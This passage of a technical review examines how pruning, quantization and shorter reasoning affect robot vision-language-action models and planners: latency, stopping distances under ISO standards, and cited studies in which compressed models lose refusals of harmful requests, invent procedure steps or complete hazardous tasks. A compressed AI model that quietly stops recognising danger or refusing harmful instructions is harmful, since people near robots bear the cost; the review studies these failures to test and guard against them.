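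The driving score also has no penalty for ignoring a traffic signal. In one scene the light turned amber and then red, and the human driver stopped. Three of the pruned models drove through after the light turned amber and ended up 64 to 104 metres past the line.

In a scene with a stationary queue ahead, two pruned models generated explanations with the right plan, to stop behind the vehicle in front, but both still caused a collision. A monitoring program that read only the explanations would have missed the danger.

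A pruned model could understand a scene poorly without colliding more often. On 500 questions about driving scenes, the original model answered 73.2% correctly and the MoOP version with 24% removed answered 68.8%. The version pruned by the path ranking alone answered 37.0%, about the same as always answering "yes", but its collision rate was no higher than the original's. With 30% removed, it answered 1.6% correctly and its collision rate nearly tripled, to 9.7%. A collision test after the first round of pruning would have given little warning of this.

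Alpamayo could do without many of the channels in its action head, a component that tolerates quantization poorly in several VLAs. Kim and colleagues removed 93.75% of the channels in the head's feed-forward layers, on top of the 24% cut, and the collision rate was 3.0%. The choice of channels again mattered, with the average path error rising from 0.95 to 3.47 metres when they removed the same number at random.

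### Why the pruning results differ

The studies can seem to contradict each other. In Li and colleagues' tests, pruned models moved slightly worse but kept working. Jabbour and colleagues' models stopped working altogether, and Kim and colleagues' best model drove at least as well as the original.

Much of the difference comes from how much each team removed. Jabbour and colleagues also pruned individual weights from OpenVLA's language model without the 2:4 restriction. Success on the spatial tasks was 85.2% with nothing removed, 80.8% with 30% removed, 31.8% with 50%, and 1.2% with 70%. Li and colleagues removed at most 20% in their LIBERO comparison, a range in which these success rates fall only slightly. The 2:4 pattern always removes half, and by then success has already collapsed. With Wanda, restricting where the zeros go made little difference, since the 2:4 version completed 31.2%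 of the tasks, compared with 31.8% without the restriction.

The amount removed doesn't explain Kim and colleagues' result. They removed whole attention heads and channels. When Chen, Han and colleagues used LLM-Pruner to remove 20% of OpenVLA's language model in a similar way, success on the spatial tasks fell to 23.4% until they retrained it. Part of the reason for the difference may be that MoOP chooses which units to remove by their effect on the path. The task probably matters too, because a car still drove fairly well after LLM-Pruner removed 24% of its model.

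Driving and walking tolerate larger errors than handling objects. Jabbour and colleagues found that the path lengths of successful and failed attempts differed by an average of 1.8 centimetres for robot arms and 3.3 metres for walking robots. An error that makes a gripper miss a cup may hardly affect a car's progress along a road. However, this tolerance applies to finishing the route, not to avoiding collisions, because a car passing a cyclist may have less than a metre to spare.

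## Timing measurements and the effect of delay on safety

Most of the simulators described so far pause while the model computes, so their results include the errors that compression causes but not any benefit from a quicker reaction. That benefit exists only if the compressed model runs faster on the robot's computer and the model's speed affects how soon the robot stops or changes course.

### Whether compressed models run faster

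Bukhari and colleagues timed 4-bit models on three NVIDIA processors: the H100, a large data-centre chip, the L4, a small server card, and the Jetson Thor. They compared each 4-bit version with its 16-bit original in the same program, and tried two ways of handling the small weights. One expands them to 16 bits before multiplying. The other also rounds the activations to 8 bits and multiplies integers. These are the times in milliseconds for one run of the model, using round-to-nearest:

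| Model | Version | H100 | L4 | Jetson Thor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 16-bit | 67 | 167 | 186 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 4-bit, expanded | 83 | 189 | 213 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 4-bit, integer | 89 | 154 | 247 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 16-bit | 77 | 286 | 255 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4-bit, expanded | 103 | 352 | 341 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4-bit, integer | – | 247 | 446 |

Only integer arithmetic on the L4 was faster than the 16-bit models. On the Thor, the only one of the three built for robots, every 4-bit version was slower, and the AWQ, GPTQ and ActQuant versions followed the same pattern. Quantizing either model this way would therefore have made a Thor-based robot react later. Energy use also rose, from 7.0 joules per run for the 16-bit $\pi_{0.5}$ to between 8.0 and 8.8 for the versions made with the three general-purpose methods.

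To run each layer, the chip has to read the weights from memory and multiply them by the activations, and the slower of these steps determines how long the layer takes. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for every token, so the number of operations per byte is at most about the number of tokens in the pass. An H100 can do about 214 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Smaller weights can speed up a layer that needs fewer operations per byte than this, because it is memory-bound. They save no time in a layer that needs more, which is compute-bound, and the chip has the extra work of unpacking them.

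The language model in $\pi_{0.5}$ processes 968 tokens in one pass and does about 498 operations per byte, which makes it compute-bound. The action head processes only ten tokens at each denoising step and does about ten operations per byte, which makes it memory-bound. The action head holds 13% of the parameters but takes 63% of the GPU's time on the H100, and 41 to 45% on the other two processors. Yet every quantizer that Bukhari and colleagues ran on $\pi_{0.5}$ shrank the backbone and left the action head at 16 bits. In one 130.5-millisecond run of the official software on the H100, the layers that the quantizers target took 11 milliseconds, so eliminating that time entirely would have made the run only 1.09 times faster.

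More than half of that run was overhead outside the GPU. Compiling the unquantized model bundles thousands of small GPU instructions into a few large ones. This cut a run from 124 to 32 milliseconds, a far larger reduction than any quantizer in the study achieved.

*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did find a speed gain from low precision on the same Thor board, using FlashRT, a program written for running VLAs quickly. With FlashRT, $\pi_{0.5}$ took 73 milliseconds per run at 16 bits, 48 at 8 bits, and 44 with part of the language model at 4 bits and nearly everything else at 8. The two studies are compatible because FlashRT uses number formats that the Thor can multiply directly, which avoids most of the unpacking, and also compresses the memory-bound action head. But FlashRT offers low precision for only two of the 18 models in the study, and only on Jetson boards.

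Xu, Tan and colleagues cut $\pi_{0.5}$'s running time from 318 to 44 milliseconds. Compiling the model made it 2.5 times faster, switching to FlashRT another 1.8 times, and using 8-bit or 4-bit numbers another 1.6 times. Most of the gain therefore came from the two software changes, although these also lowered the precision of some 32-bit calculations.

Better software can still change what the robot does. When the team compared outputs on 11 camera frames, two separately started copies of the same compiled $\pi_{0.5}$ gave opposite gripper commands for one frame, one open and one closed, although repeated runs within one copy barely differed. Such a flip could make a robot drop something it was carrying, so an engineer who changes only the software still has a reason to repeat the safety tests. The team did not run tasks with these versions, so no one knows how often a flip would matter.

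### Why model size predicts latency poorly

Across the 18 models, one run on the Thor took anywhere from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds before optimisation. The number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation on the Thor and 15% on an AMD computer of similar size. Xu, Tan and colleagues found that the number of passes needed to generate a movement mattered much more. If $N$ is that number, $t$ the time for each pass, and $T_{\text{other}}$ the time for everything else, then the latency is

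$$T\approx T_{\text{other}}+N\,t$$

GR00T N1.7 has 3.1 billion parameters, denoises in a few steps and takes 119 milliseconds per run. VLA-0 has 3.8 billion parameters but takes 53 times as long, because it writes its movements out as digits. This requires 208 tokens, each with its own pass through the language model. *ScaleVLA* (2026) presents a model with 552 billion parameters that takes 216 milliseconds, compared with 115 for a 2-billion-parameter model. The larger model uses only some of its parameters for each token and needs four data-centre GPUs to reach that speed.

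A smaller model that still outputs one token at a time may therefore not react any sooner than a larger one that doesn't. Cutting denoising steps is a more reliable way to reduce delay. Each step of the uncompiled $\pi_{0.5}$ takes about 15 milliseconds on the Thor, so going from ten steps to four would save roughly 90 milliseconds.

These figures are medians, but a safety calculation should use the slowest run. The median and slowest times are close for most models, but one version of MolmoAct2 generates more tokens for some scenes than for others, and its latency varied by 122% over 24 frames of a single task.

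A model can also generate movements quickly but react slowly. Xu, Tan and colleagues count a model as keeping up if it generates movements as fast as LIBERO uses them, which is 20 per second. The uncompiled $\pi_{0.5}$ passes easily because each 405-millisecond run produces 50 movements. But under LIBERO's standard setting for this model, the robot carries out all 50, so by the formula for observation age given earlier, the last one relies on an image 2.9 seconds old. VLA-Adapter takes longer per movement, but it produces only eight at a time, in 93 milliseconds, and the last one relies on an image 0.44 seconds old. The team recommends longer chunks as one way to keep up. This is sound advice for smooth motion, but longer chunks would delay the robot's response to a person stepping in.

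### How delay adds to the distance a robot needs

Some industrial robots work near people without a fence. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before the two can touch. ISO/TS 15066 provided the first comprehensive framework for this kind of shared work in 2016, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The current standard, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), includes most of that specification's requirements and has a binding annex on separation distance.

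*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the distance under ISO/TS 15066. Added together, they give

$$S_p=v_h\,(T_r+T_s)+v_r\,T_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other, $T_r$ is the system's reaction time, and $T_s$ and $S_s$ are the time and distance the robot needs to brake. $C$ allows for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

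Suppose a robot relies on its VLA to detect people. Each run of the model takes 275 milliseconds, and the robot then moves for 250 milliseconds before the camera takes the next image. If a person steps in just after the camera takes an image, the robot responds only after the next run. Its reaction time is therefore $0.275+0.250+0.275=0.80$ seconds. If compression cuts each run to 100 milliseconds, the reaction time falls to 0.45 seconds.

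Let the person walk at 1.6 m/s, the speed that the related standard ISO 13855 assumes, and the robot move at 1.0 m/s. Reaction time counts against both of them, so the saving is

$$(1.6+1.0)\times(0.80-0.45)=0.91\ \text{m}$$

If braking takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres, and the three allowances add up to 0.12 metres, the required distance falls from 2.83 to 1.92 metres.

The designer can keep this saving as extra margin or use it to run the robot faster. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) rearranges the requirement to give the highest speed allowed at the current distance. With 1.92 metres available and the same brakes, the slower system would have to limit the robot to about 0.39 m/s, while the faster one could allow 1.0 m/s. A factory that chose the higher speed would get more work done with no more margin than before. If a sensor then failed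 and the robot hit someone, it would have more than six times as much kinetic energy as at 0.39 m/s.

### Stops that don't depend on the model

On most industrial robots, compressing the VLA would save none of that 0.91 metres, because separate equipment detects the person. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. The robot slows down when a person enters the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one. The reaction time in the formula is then that of the scanner, the safety controller and the robot's drives, so the stop is the same whether the VLA takes 100 milliseconds or six seconds per run. The worked example in *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes a reaction time of 0.08 seconds.

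Engineers keep the safety function separate from the vision-language-action model (VLA) because a safety function has to meet a set level of reliability. ISO gives these levels in a binding annex and refers to general standards for safety-related control systems. An engineer can estimate how often a scanner and its wiring will fail. No one can yet do this for a VLA, whose outputs, and sometimes latency, depend on the camera images.

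A separate stop doesn't prevent every accident, however. A scanner set up to detect people won't prevent the arm from knocking a glass off a table or pulling too hard on a stuck drawer. In those cases, safety depends on the robot's low-level controllers and on how soon the VLA corrects itself.

Legged robots raise a further difficulty because they can fall over when they lose power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a light curtain and safety controller for a humanoid, but notes that the stopping time still depends on the robot's uncertified balancing software and on where the robot is in its stride. If a neural network does the balancing, anyone who compresses it would therefore have to measure the stopping time again, even if the light curtain is unchanged.

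ISO 10218-2 also excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, and doesn't cover the driving motion of robots on mobile platforms. A household robot may have no scanner of this kind. If it detects people only with an AI model, the model's delay adds directly to the robot's stopping distance.

### Trading accuracy for speed

Where the model's delay does matter, compression may shorten it while making the movements worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Speedup Paradox*, set out a way to weigh these effects. If the original model takes $T_{\text{inf}}$ per run, compression reduces this to a fraction $\alpha$, and each chunk has $n$ movements lasting $T_{\text{act}}$, then a task that needs $N$ chunks takes

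$$T_{\text{task}}=N\,(\alpha\,T_{\text{inf}}+n\,T_{\text{act}})$$

Compression lowers $\alpha$ but can raise $N$, because a robot that misses a grasp has to try again. Suppose each chunk takes 0.4 seconds for the model to run and 0.8 seconds for the arm to move, so that 20 chunks take 24 seconds. Doubling the model's speed cuts each chunk to 1.0 second. If poorer movements then raise the number of chunks to 25, the task takes 25 seconds, and the arm spends 20 seconds moving among the objects instead of 16.

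Wang and colleagues tested four combinations of model and task in simulators where the objects stay still. In three of them, mild compression or overlap reduced the time taken to complete the task, and stronger settings increased it again. In the fourth, where a quantized model turned off a microwave, every compressed version was slower than the original. The reported times are averages over successful attempts only, so they leave out the worst effects.

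Delay also makes the robot's information about moving objects out of date. If the robot first acts on an image after a delay $D$, and its surroundings change at a rate $\omega$, they have changed by $D\omega$ by the time it acts. A faster, cruder model acts on a more recent image, which shows more accurately where things are.

To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues used Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator, and a small network that generates movements by denoising. They varied the number of denoising steps with no delay, and then kept five steps and added delay artificially. Each setting had 1,024 attempts. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the tasks:

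| Denoising steps | Added delay | Grasp | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 96.8 | 86.1 | 74.1 |
| 5 | 17 ms | 69.8 | 85.5 | 59.3 |
| 5 | 33 ms | 22.2 | 84.6 | 53.8 |
| 5 | 67 ms | 19.5 | 81.3 | 28.1 |
| 3 | none | 96.7 | 87.0 | 76.3 |
| 1 | none | 98.3 | 73.3 | 7.6 |

In the Grasp task, a delay of 67 milliseconds cut success from 97% to 20% with no change to the model, which is strong evidence that delay by itself causes failures. The effect depends heavily on the task. The same delay barely affected Half-cheetah, a running task in which cruder movements did more harm than the delay did.

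The team then simulated the network with the latencies they had measured on a Jetson AGX Orin limited to 15 watts. Compressing denoising from five steps to one raised the success rate in Grasp from 23% to 98%, but lowered it in Walker from 29% to 3%. Three steps succeeded 51% of the time in Walker.

These tasks are unusually quick, and 67 milliseconds is less than any of the 18 VLAs took on the Thor before optimisation. Most robot arm jobs tolerate much longer delays. The team's test with an actual VLA is less conclusive. In a simulator with moving objects, a model called DynamicVLA succeeded in 76% of attempts with two denoising steps, 68% with one and 70% with ten. With 50 attempts per setting, chance could explain these differences. Making the objects move 25% faster cut the average success rate from 72% to 41%.

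### Results on a physical arm

Wang and colleagues also had a UR5e, a common industrial arm, pick a cube off a conveyor moving at 6.25 centimetres per second. An attempt scored two points if the gripper held the cube, one if only one finger touched it, and none if it missed. The model ran on a desktop graphics card, the RTX 4070, and the team lengthened its latency to imitate a Jetson AGX Orin at 30 watts. Each figure is the total for 30 attempts, out of a possible 60:

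| Computer | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4070 | 0 | 20 | 48 | 50 |
| AGX Orin, imitated | 0 | 15 | 45 | 26 |

On the emulated Orin, cutting the denoising steps from 16 to 4 raised the score from 26 to 45. On the desktop card, the same cut made almost no difference. An engineer who tuned the model on the desktop card would probably choose 16 steps, and the robot would then perform badly on its onboard computer. With one step, the model scored zero on both, so faster reactions can't make up for movements that poor.

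The score does not measure safety. It awards a point when a single finger knocks the cube sideways but none when the gripper closes on empty air, even though the miss would be safer if the object were a glass or a person's hand.

The team tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on a stationary cube, with five attempts at each setting. On the desktop card, the model ran faster with one denoising step than with ten, but the arm took longer to finish the task, at 44.6 seconds compared with 37.1. With latency imitating an Orin at 50 watts, the arm finished fastest with five steps, taking 108.5 seconds compared with 119.2 for ten, although five attempts are too few to be sure of that difference.

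Fewer steps also made the motion rougher. The average squared jerk of the gripper was 0.283 m²/s⁶ with ten steps, 0.334 with five and 0.512 with one, so typical jerk was about 35% higher with one step than with ten. Li and colleagues found the same effect in simulation. Using fewer steps helps a robot keep up with moving objects, but the rougher motion may make it more likely to spill what it carries.

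### Computing while the arm moves

Asynchronous inference hides the model's latency but does not reduce it. The software takes a new image and starts the next run while $n'$ movements of the current chunk remain. When the first new movement begins, the image it is based on is $\max(T_{\text{inf}},\,n'T_{\text{act}})$ old, where $T_{\text{inf}}$ is the duration of a model run and $T_{\text{act}}$ is the duration of a movement.

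Wang and colleagues ran $\pi_{0.5}$ with chunks of five movements, at 30 movements per second. If each run of the model takes 100 milliseconds, their timing model gives the figures below. The reaction time assumes a person appears just after the camera takes an image, and the last column assumes the arm travels at 1 m/s whenever it is moving.

| When the next run starts | Movements per second | Image age at first movement | Longest reaction time | Arm travel before it reacts |
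|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the chunk ends | 19 | 100 ms | 367 ms | 17 cm |
| Three movements early | 30 | 100 ms | 267 ms | 27 cm |
| Five movements early | 30 | 167 ms | 333 ms | 33 cm |

Starting three movements early removes the pauses and shortens the longest reaction time by 100 milliseconds. But without the pauses the arm moves continuously, so it travels 10 centimetres further before it responds. This makes the smoother robot more dangerous to someone standing still within reach of the arm. Starting five movements early gives no further speed and uses older images.

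The arm has also moved by the time the new chunk starts. Wang and colleagues simulated this mismatch by giving the model images that were $n'$ steps old. As $n'$ rose, the gripper took longer paths and missed more grasps before it completed the task. The best overlap was larger on fast computers than on slow ones. The researchers did not record collisions, but longer paths and repeated grasps give the arm more chances to hit something.

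Wang and colleagues reduce the mismatch with VLASH, a method that uses the movements already planned to predict where the arm will be when the new chunk starts. They retrain the model to work from that prediction. Real-time chunking, described earlier, makes the new chunk continue smoothly from the old one. Both methods correct for the robot's own motion, which the software can predict because it issued the commands, but they cannot correct for a person who moved after the camera took the image. In the example above, real-time chunking would commit the arm to three more movements, or 10 centimetres of travel at 1 m/s, unless a separate stop could interrupt them.

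## Tests of whether compressed models still recognise danger and refuse harmful instructions

A robot that reacts quickly and moves gently can still do harm if it hands a knife to a toddler when asked. To prevent this, its software has to recognise that an instruction or a scene is dangerous, then refuse or find a safer way to do the job. On many robots, that judgement is made by a planner, the language model or embodied reasoning model that gives the VLA its instructions.

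Most tests of danger recognition and refusal in compressed models use ordinary text and image models, and many of the harmful requests concern things like phishing emails rather than physical hazards such as stoves and knives. The results apply best to planners, which are often models of the same type. They apply less well to VLAs, which output movements and cannot refuse in words.

### Refusals after pruning and quantization

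Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, compressed LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They gave each version 420 harmful requests. In 226 of these the harm lay in the text, in 150 it lay in the image, and in 44 the image contained harmful writing. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then sorted the answers into three groups. The figures are percentages:

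| Version | Coherent refusal | Incoherent output | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 |
| 10% pruned (Wanda) | 37.0 | 1.4 | 61.6 |
| 20% pruned | 35.6 | 2.1 | 62.3 |
| 30% pruned | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 |
| 50% pruned | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 |
| 4-bit | 33.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 |

The half-pruned model complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. Counting every answer that did not comply as a refusal would make the refusal rate appear to rise from 39% to 44%, but half of the pruned model's "refusals" were gibberish. Among coherent answers, the refusal rate fell from 39% to 28%.

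If a planner outputs gibberish, the robot might stop, provided its software rejects plans it can't parse. But the model has not recognised any danger, and it may answer the next harmful request coherently. A VLA lacks even this accidental protection. Jabbour and colleagues' pruned OpenVLA completed no tasks but kept moving and breaking safety rules.

The loss at 4 bits is less certain than the loss from heavy pruning. It is about 21 of 420 requests, or 5 points, which is within the margin of error of about 6.5 points if we treat the two runs as independent. The original model also complied with most of the harmful requests, so there were few refusals for compression to remove.

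Elluru and colleagues looked for a small set of parts in LLaVA that engineers could protect during compression. They ranked the parts by their influence on refusal and pruned half the weights in the top 30. The model then refused 32.5% of the time, almost the same as the 32.6% average for random sets of equal size. Pruning the 51 less influential parts did more harm, with 27.7% refusals and 12.6% incoherent output. In OpenVLA-OFT, leaving one sensitive layer unquantized restored the robot's movements, but refusal in LLaVA seems to depend on too many parts for that approach to work.

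Compression can also weaken the perception a model needs to judge danger. Elluru and colleagues compressed only the vision encoder and projector of a smaller model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Its accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell from 47.9% to 45.6% at 4 bits and to 42.0% with half the weights removed. A household robot would need that skill to read the warning label on a bottle.

### Cases where safety held

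The effect on refusals varies widely between models. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, applied seven compression methods to two text models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), refusal of harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless requests that merely sound alarming. A score of 100 means that the compressed model did as well as its original:

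| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 100.7 | 76.7 |
| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 95.7 | 89.3 |
| SparseGPT (another pruning method), 50% | 100.9 | 78.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 98.0 | 93.1 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 101.9 | 96.3 |

AWQ and GPTQ both store weights in 4 bits, but their scores on LLaMA differ by almost 14 points. Distilled models scored between 72 and 86, worse than most.

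Across 17 compressed versions, retained performance on ordinary tasks didn't predict retained safety (rank correlation −0.04). With so few versions, the true correlation could be from about −0.5 to +0.45, but even at +0.45, a task score would be a poor substitute for a safety test.

Some of the high safety scores may reflect damage to the models. The LLaMA model pruned to 50% with Wanda kept its full safety score while its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. On Qwen, pruning in the 2:4 pattern lowered mathematics accuracy more than unrestricted pruning did, but resulted in a higher safety score. The scoring has no separate category for incoherent answers, so a model that could no longer produce a useful harmful answer might be counted as safe.

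Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a size that a robot's computer could hold. They gave each model 100 harmful prompts and counted those that the original refused but the compressed version answered. These lost refusals ranged from 0 to 14 per 100 prompts. Gemma-2-2B lost at most 4, while the larger Mistral-7B lost 9 with its weights stored at 4 bits. Llama-3.2-1B lost 14 after pruning removed 20% of its weights.

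The paper concludes that compression systematically degrades these protections, but its figures also show changes in the other direction. When compressed to 4 bits, Llama-3.2-1B changed its response to 21 prompts, losing five refusals and gaining 16. In 18 of the 24 compressed versions, at least as many answers moved towards refusal as away from it.

The method for detecting refusals was also crude. The program counted any answer containing a word such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, even if the answer called a chemical mixture dangerous and then explained how to make it. The results still show that a compressed model refuses a different set of requests from its original. An engineer who tested a robot's planner only before compressing it would not know which requests the compressed planner refuses.

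In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) looked inside six text models for signs that they recognised danger before they began to answer. At each layer, they estimated which words the model was closest to producing and counted those related to danger, illegality or refusal. They then calculated how often a dangerous prompt gave a higher count than a harmless one that used alarming words (50% would be chance).

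Quantization to 8 bits changed this figure by about one percentage point at most. At 4 bits, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 89.5% to 85.4%, while Gemma-2-9B stayed at 97.5%. None of the six models gave more harmful answers at 4 bits than at 16. Qwen3-1.7B gave them to 18.8% of the dangerous prompts, compared with 20.4% at 16 bits. This is good evidence that moderate quantization can leave refusals intact, at least for plainly worded requests. The tests did not include dangers that depend on what is in the room, which are harder to recognise.

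### Invented steps in a procedure

Engineers often approve a compressed language model using general quality checks such as perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. But perplexity can change little even when a model's behaviour changes a lot. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) removed half of Mistral-7B's weights and found that perplexity rose by only 3.5%, while the rate of stereotyped answers rose by 83.7%.

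Kennedy and Kennedy (2026) found a failure of this kind that matters more for robots in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*. They wrote artificial operating procedures, each with ten ordered steps and an eleventh that depended on whether the system was in maintenance mode. They showed the model two procedures at once, asked it to list the exact steps of one, and counted the steps in its answer that were not part of that procedure. The main test used 24 procedures, two wordings and three random seeds, giving 144 comparisons between each compressed model and its original.

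Most of the failures came from low-rank compression, which keeps only the strongest directions in each layer's weights. Kennedy and Kennedy compared it with magnitude pruning that did similar or greater damage to perplexity:

| Model | Compression | Perplexity (original = 1) | Extra invented steps per answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Low-rank, mild | 1.07 | +1.73 | 1.08 to 2.42 |
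| Mistral-7B | Low-rank, stronger | 1.20 | +2.93 | 2.15 to 3.75 |
| Mistral-7B | Pruning | 1.18 | −0.15 | −0.38 to 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | Low-rank | 1.17 | +0.21 | 0.04 to 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, mild | 1.09 | +0.06 | 0.00 to 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, stronger | 1.29 | +1.29 | 0.74 to 1.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning | 1.29 | +0.07 | 0.02 to 0.13 |

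The paper treats a perplexity of up to 1.15 times the original's as acceptable. Only the Mistral model clearly met that limit and still invented steps. The Qwen model was slightly over the limit at 1.17, although the paper counts it as a pass. The Llama model that met the limit invented almost nothing. The evidence that a model can pass the usual checks and still fail therefore comes mainly from one model. The contrast between low-rank compression and pruning is better supported because it appears in all three models.

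Kennedy and Kennedy attribute the failures to errors that are both large and concentrated in a few directions. As with errors in movement, scattered ones may partly cancel while concentrated ones add up. Their proposed screen measures both properties from the weights alone. If $\Delta W_t$ is the change that compression made to layer $t$, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of its $i$-th strongest direction, they compute

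$$c=\frac{\sum_t\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i^2(\Delta W_t)}{\sum_t\lVert\Delta W_t\rVert_F^2},\qquad r=\frac{\sum_t\lVert\Delta W_t\rVert_F^2}{\sum_t\lVert W_t\rVert_F^2}$$

Here $c$ is the share of the error in the eight strongest directions of each layer, and $r$ is the size of the error relative to the weights. The screen rejects a model if both $c>0.007$ and $r>0.01$. The mild Mistral version has $c=0.0080$ and $r=0.016$, so it fails. The pruned Mistral has twice the error, $r=0.032$, but passes because its $c$ of 0.0054 is below the threshold.

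The screen classified all six Mistral and Llama versions correctly, but its thresholds were fitted to those same six. Kennedy and Kennedy don't claim it can distinguish a good quantized model from a bad one, which limits its use for robots, where quantization is the more common method. They found that moderate quantization passed the procedure test but a heavier setting failed, with 0.10 extra steps per answer.

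A robot could carry out a step that its planner invented. Suppose a planner has instructions for rinsing a coffee machine and for descaling a kettle, and it inserts "add descaler to the tank" into the coffee routine. A person reading the list might notice the error, but no one has that chance if the planner sends each step straight to a VLA. A hazard check that looks at one step at a time might also accept it, because adding descaler to a tank is sometimes correct. Where a written procedure exists, ordinary software could compare the plan with it before the robot moves, but this would not help with open-ended requests such as "tidy the kitchen".

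### Shorter reasoning

Engineers also save time by shortening the reasoning that a planner writes out before it answers. On a computer that generates 20 tokens per second, cutting 180 tokens saves nine seconds. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested the effect of such cuts on safety in several text models. They compared the most methods on Qwen3-8B, using 400 harmful requests and 176 harmful tasks that require several actions with software tools:

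| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe answers to harmful requests (%) | Harmful multi-step tasks completed (%) | Reasoning length on harmful requests (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8 | 55.5 | 682 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8 | 61.7 | 553 |
| L1-Max | 58.0 | 61.3 | 505 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 54.3 | 500 |
| Instruction to "be concise" | 63.0 | 52.0 | 880 |
| Preference training | 65.0 | 55.4 | 648 |

L1 retrains the model by reinforcement learning to keep its reasoning to a set length. The model's safety score fell by about ten points, while its scores on multilingual questions and on identifying questions that have no answer rose. An engineer who checked only those two abilities would have concluded that the retrained model was better. The other losses, of 3.5 to 5.8 points, could be due to chance.

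Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither directly. One is that retraining overwrites the weights that refusals depend on. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, and their own results fit this explanation. L1-Max and TokenSkip produced reasoning of almost the same length, but L1-Max lost 10.8 points, while TokenSkip, which they class as needing no training, lost 3.5. Retraining doesn't always reduce safety, however. Their preference training, which taught models to favour answers both shorter and better, raised the share of safe answers from 71.5% to 82.2% on a related model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

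The Qwen3-8B results do not fit the other explanation, which is that written reasoning gives the model a chance to notice that a request is harmful, and shortening it removes that chance. If so, safety should fall as the reasoning gets shorter. But TokenSkip gave the shortest reasoning and one of the smallest losses in safety, while the instruction to be concise lowered the safety score even though it made the reasoning on harmful requests longer. A better test would stop the same model's reasoning at different points without changing its weights.

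A combined score for safety and efficiency can hide losses like these. Zeng and colleagues square the ratio of the new safety score to the old one, then multiply it by the square root of the factor by which the reasoning was shortened. For one 32-billion-parameter model, halving the length of the reasoning lowered the share of safe answers from 64.2% to 54.2%, but the combined score was 1.02, a slight net benefit. On a robot, saving time on every task would not make up for carrying out more of the harmful ones.

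### Whether VLAs refuse at all

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) directly tested the judgement of VLAs using pairs of simulated tasks, one safe and one dangerous, that need the same movements. In one pair, the robot places a power bank on a tray or on a stove. They trained four VLAs only on the safe tasks and then gave them the dangerous ones. As the models got better at the safe tasks with further training, they also completed more of the dangerous ones.

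Tests on a physical Franka Panda arm gave the same result, using harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin in place of a baby. After training on safe tasks alone, $\pi_0$ completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. A VLA trained this way rarely refuses dangerous tasks, so compression has few refusals to remove.

Chen, Gao and colleagues also added demonstrations in which the arm approaches the dangerous task and then withdraws. On the physical arm, the completion rate fell to 0.4% for dangerous tasks and was 47.4% for safe ones. A VLA trained this way has a safety behaviour that compression could weaken. In simulation, most of the remaining failures came from pairs of tasks that look alike, such as handing a baby a safe object and handing it an unsafe one. If rounding flips decisions that were already uncertain, as Bukhari and colleagues suggest, these would be the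 pairs to test first after quantization.

Such a test should not count only completed tasks, because a clumsier robot also completes fewer dangerous ones. *HazardArena* therefore also records whether the robot reaches the point just before harm becomes hard to avoid. On the task of pushing an object into a power socket, a model called NORA succeeded in 34% of attempts and VLA-Adapter in 36%, which would make NORA look slightly safer. But NORA reached that point in 62% of attempts, compared with 46% for VLA-Adapter.

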